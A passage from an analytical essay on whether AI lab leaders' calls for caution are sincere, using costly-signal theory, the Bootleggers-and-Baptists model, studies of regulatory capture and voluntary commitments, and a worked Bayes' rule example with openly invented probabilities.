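- Instalment costs continue over time. Keeping outside evaluators in the building is an example.
- Reducible costs are high at first, but the sender can recover some of them later. A lab that invests in making its models easier to understand may end up with a better product.

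The paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic. It described OpenAI's detailed document on GPT-4's risks as a serious effort to signal caution, but argued that the release of ChatGPT, which had pushed rivals to hurry, overshadowed this document. It interpreted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a sign of restraint.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. Altman complained to her about it shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023, and she left the board as part of the deal that brought him back. Her praise for a competitor did not obviously serve OpenAI's interests, which makes the comparison more credible. But she was not a neutral observer of OpenAI's management, and readers should consider that when they weigh her verdict.

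Anthropic explained its decision to hold back Claude about a year later, so the decision could not have signalled anything to the public in 2022. Restraint that nobody sees can still be very good evidence of motive, because it earns no public praise. If someone found a dated internal message from 2022 that gave safety as the reason, it would be stronger evidence than a public announcement of the same decision.

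Anthropic's strategy makes it harder to tell whether its caution is sincere. Amodei's November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates will name a practice to seem a good fit. If Amodei is right, caution attracts staff, which makes up for some of what Anthropic gives up by being cautious. That may be good for safety, but it means outsiders can learn less about his motives from the company's caution.

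### When conviction and profit favour the same rule

Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, described alliances of this kind in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists thought drinking was wrong, so they supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they sold illegal liquor while the shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups and mention only the Baptists. The two groups never had to meet, and the bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere. A lab leader can likewise sincerely believe in a restriction and also profit from it.

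People with different motives can agree on a goal and still want different details. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act pushed new coal plants to install smoke-cleaning equipment even if they burned cleaner coal. This gave environmentalists cleaner plants and let producers of dirty coal keep their customers. Someone who looked only at the goal of clean air would have missed the coal producers' influence.

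The details of the labs' proposals therefore deserve more attention than their titles. A compute threshold low enough to cover small firms, or a federal law that cancels stricter state rules, would serve a lab's commercial interests. In November, Amodei insisted that states may go further and that victims may still sue, which is harder to explain by self-interest, although Anthropic's leaked draft in October would have overridden several kinds of state rules.

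Research suggests that regulatory capture may not take the form Sacks describes. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some aims over others. The interviews only record opinions, but they suggest that a lab that blocks a strict law may be capturing its regulator just as much as one that asks for a complicated law.

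Studies of past promises also help us judge new ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Still, a voluntary promise from an AI company is no guarantee, and OpenAI's score suggests that a company's reputation can be a poor guide to whether it keeps its promises.

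### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. We estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. We divide the first number by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

This example starts with even odds that an imaginary lab leader wants a slowdown even if it seriously harms the company. **All the likelihoods below are invented.**

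| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned of danger before founding the lab | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| Dropped a commitment to pause | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Delayed a training run at real cost | 40% | 10% | 4 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |

The early warning is only weak evidence that the leader wants a slowdown, because founders who don't want a slowdown often gave early warnings too. It would be much stronger evidence that the leader believes AI is dangerous. If 80% of founders who believe this had warned early, and only 10% of those who don't, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and the warning would raise the probability that the leader believes it from 50% to 89%.

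The delay has the largest effect in the table only because of the assumption that few insincere leaders would accept such a cost. Suppose the company also had a business reason to delay, so that 30% of insincere leaders would have delayed too. The ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the final probability from 76% to 52%. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's six-week delay is about what share of insincere leaders would have done it.

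The calculation goes wrong if we count the same evidence more than once. A defender who finds four early warnings by the same leader and multiplies the odds by 1.6 for each would raise the final probability to 93%. But someone who has warned about AI once will probably do it again, sincere or not. The ratio for the second quotation should therefore compare how likely it is under each claim *given the first*. If those probabilities are 95% and 90%, the ratio is only about 1.06.

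Critics make the same mistake when they count a dropped pledge, the headlines about it, and a later column that cites the headlines as three separate pieces of evidence against a company's credibility. In the example, that would cut the final probability from 76% to 44%. The real record also contains many statements that are not independent of each other. The founders read one another's drafts, Altman and Musk partly echoed Amodei's September call, and Anthropic's prospectus and November essay probably describe the same delay.

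### What the evidence can't separate

People within a company can hold different beliefs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, was still on the staff then. Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Many of his colleagues presumably didn't object to that work. A lab's decision may only show who won the internal argument, so when Anthropic delays one model and releases another, different people may have prevailed each time.

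One person can also have mixed motives. An executive who fears AI and owns billions of dollars of AI company shares may not know how much the fear and the shares each influence a decision. People tend to find arguments more convincing when the conclusion suits them. We can't correct for this by asking the executive, who would sincerely give the wrong answer.

Some of the explanations also predict the same behaviour. Amodei says labs need an exemption from competition law so they can coordinate on safety, and Doctorow says they want one so they can stop competing. Either motive would lead a lab to ask for an exemption, so we learn almost nothing about motives from such requests, however many labs make.

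A useful test needs a case in which the explanations predict different behavior. If Anthropic fell well behind its rivals and still asked for a slowdown that would keep it behind, the wish to protect a lead could not explain the request. Doctorow's explanation still could, because a lab in third place can also want to escape an expensive race.
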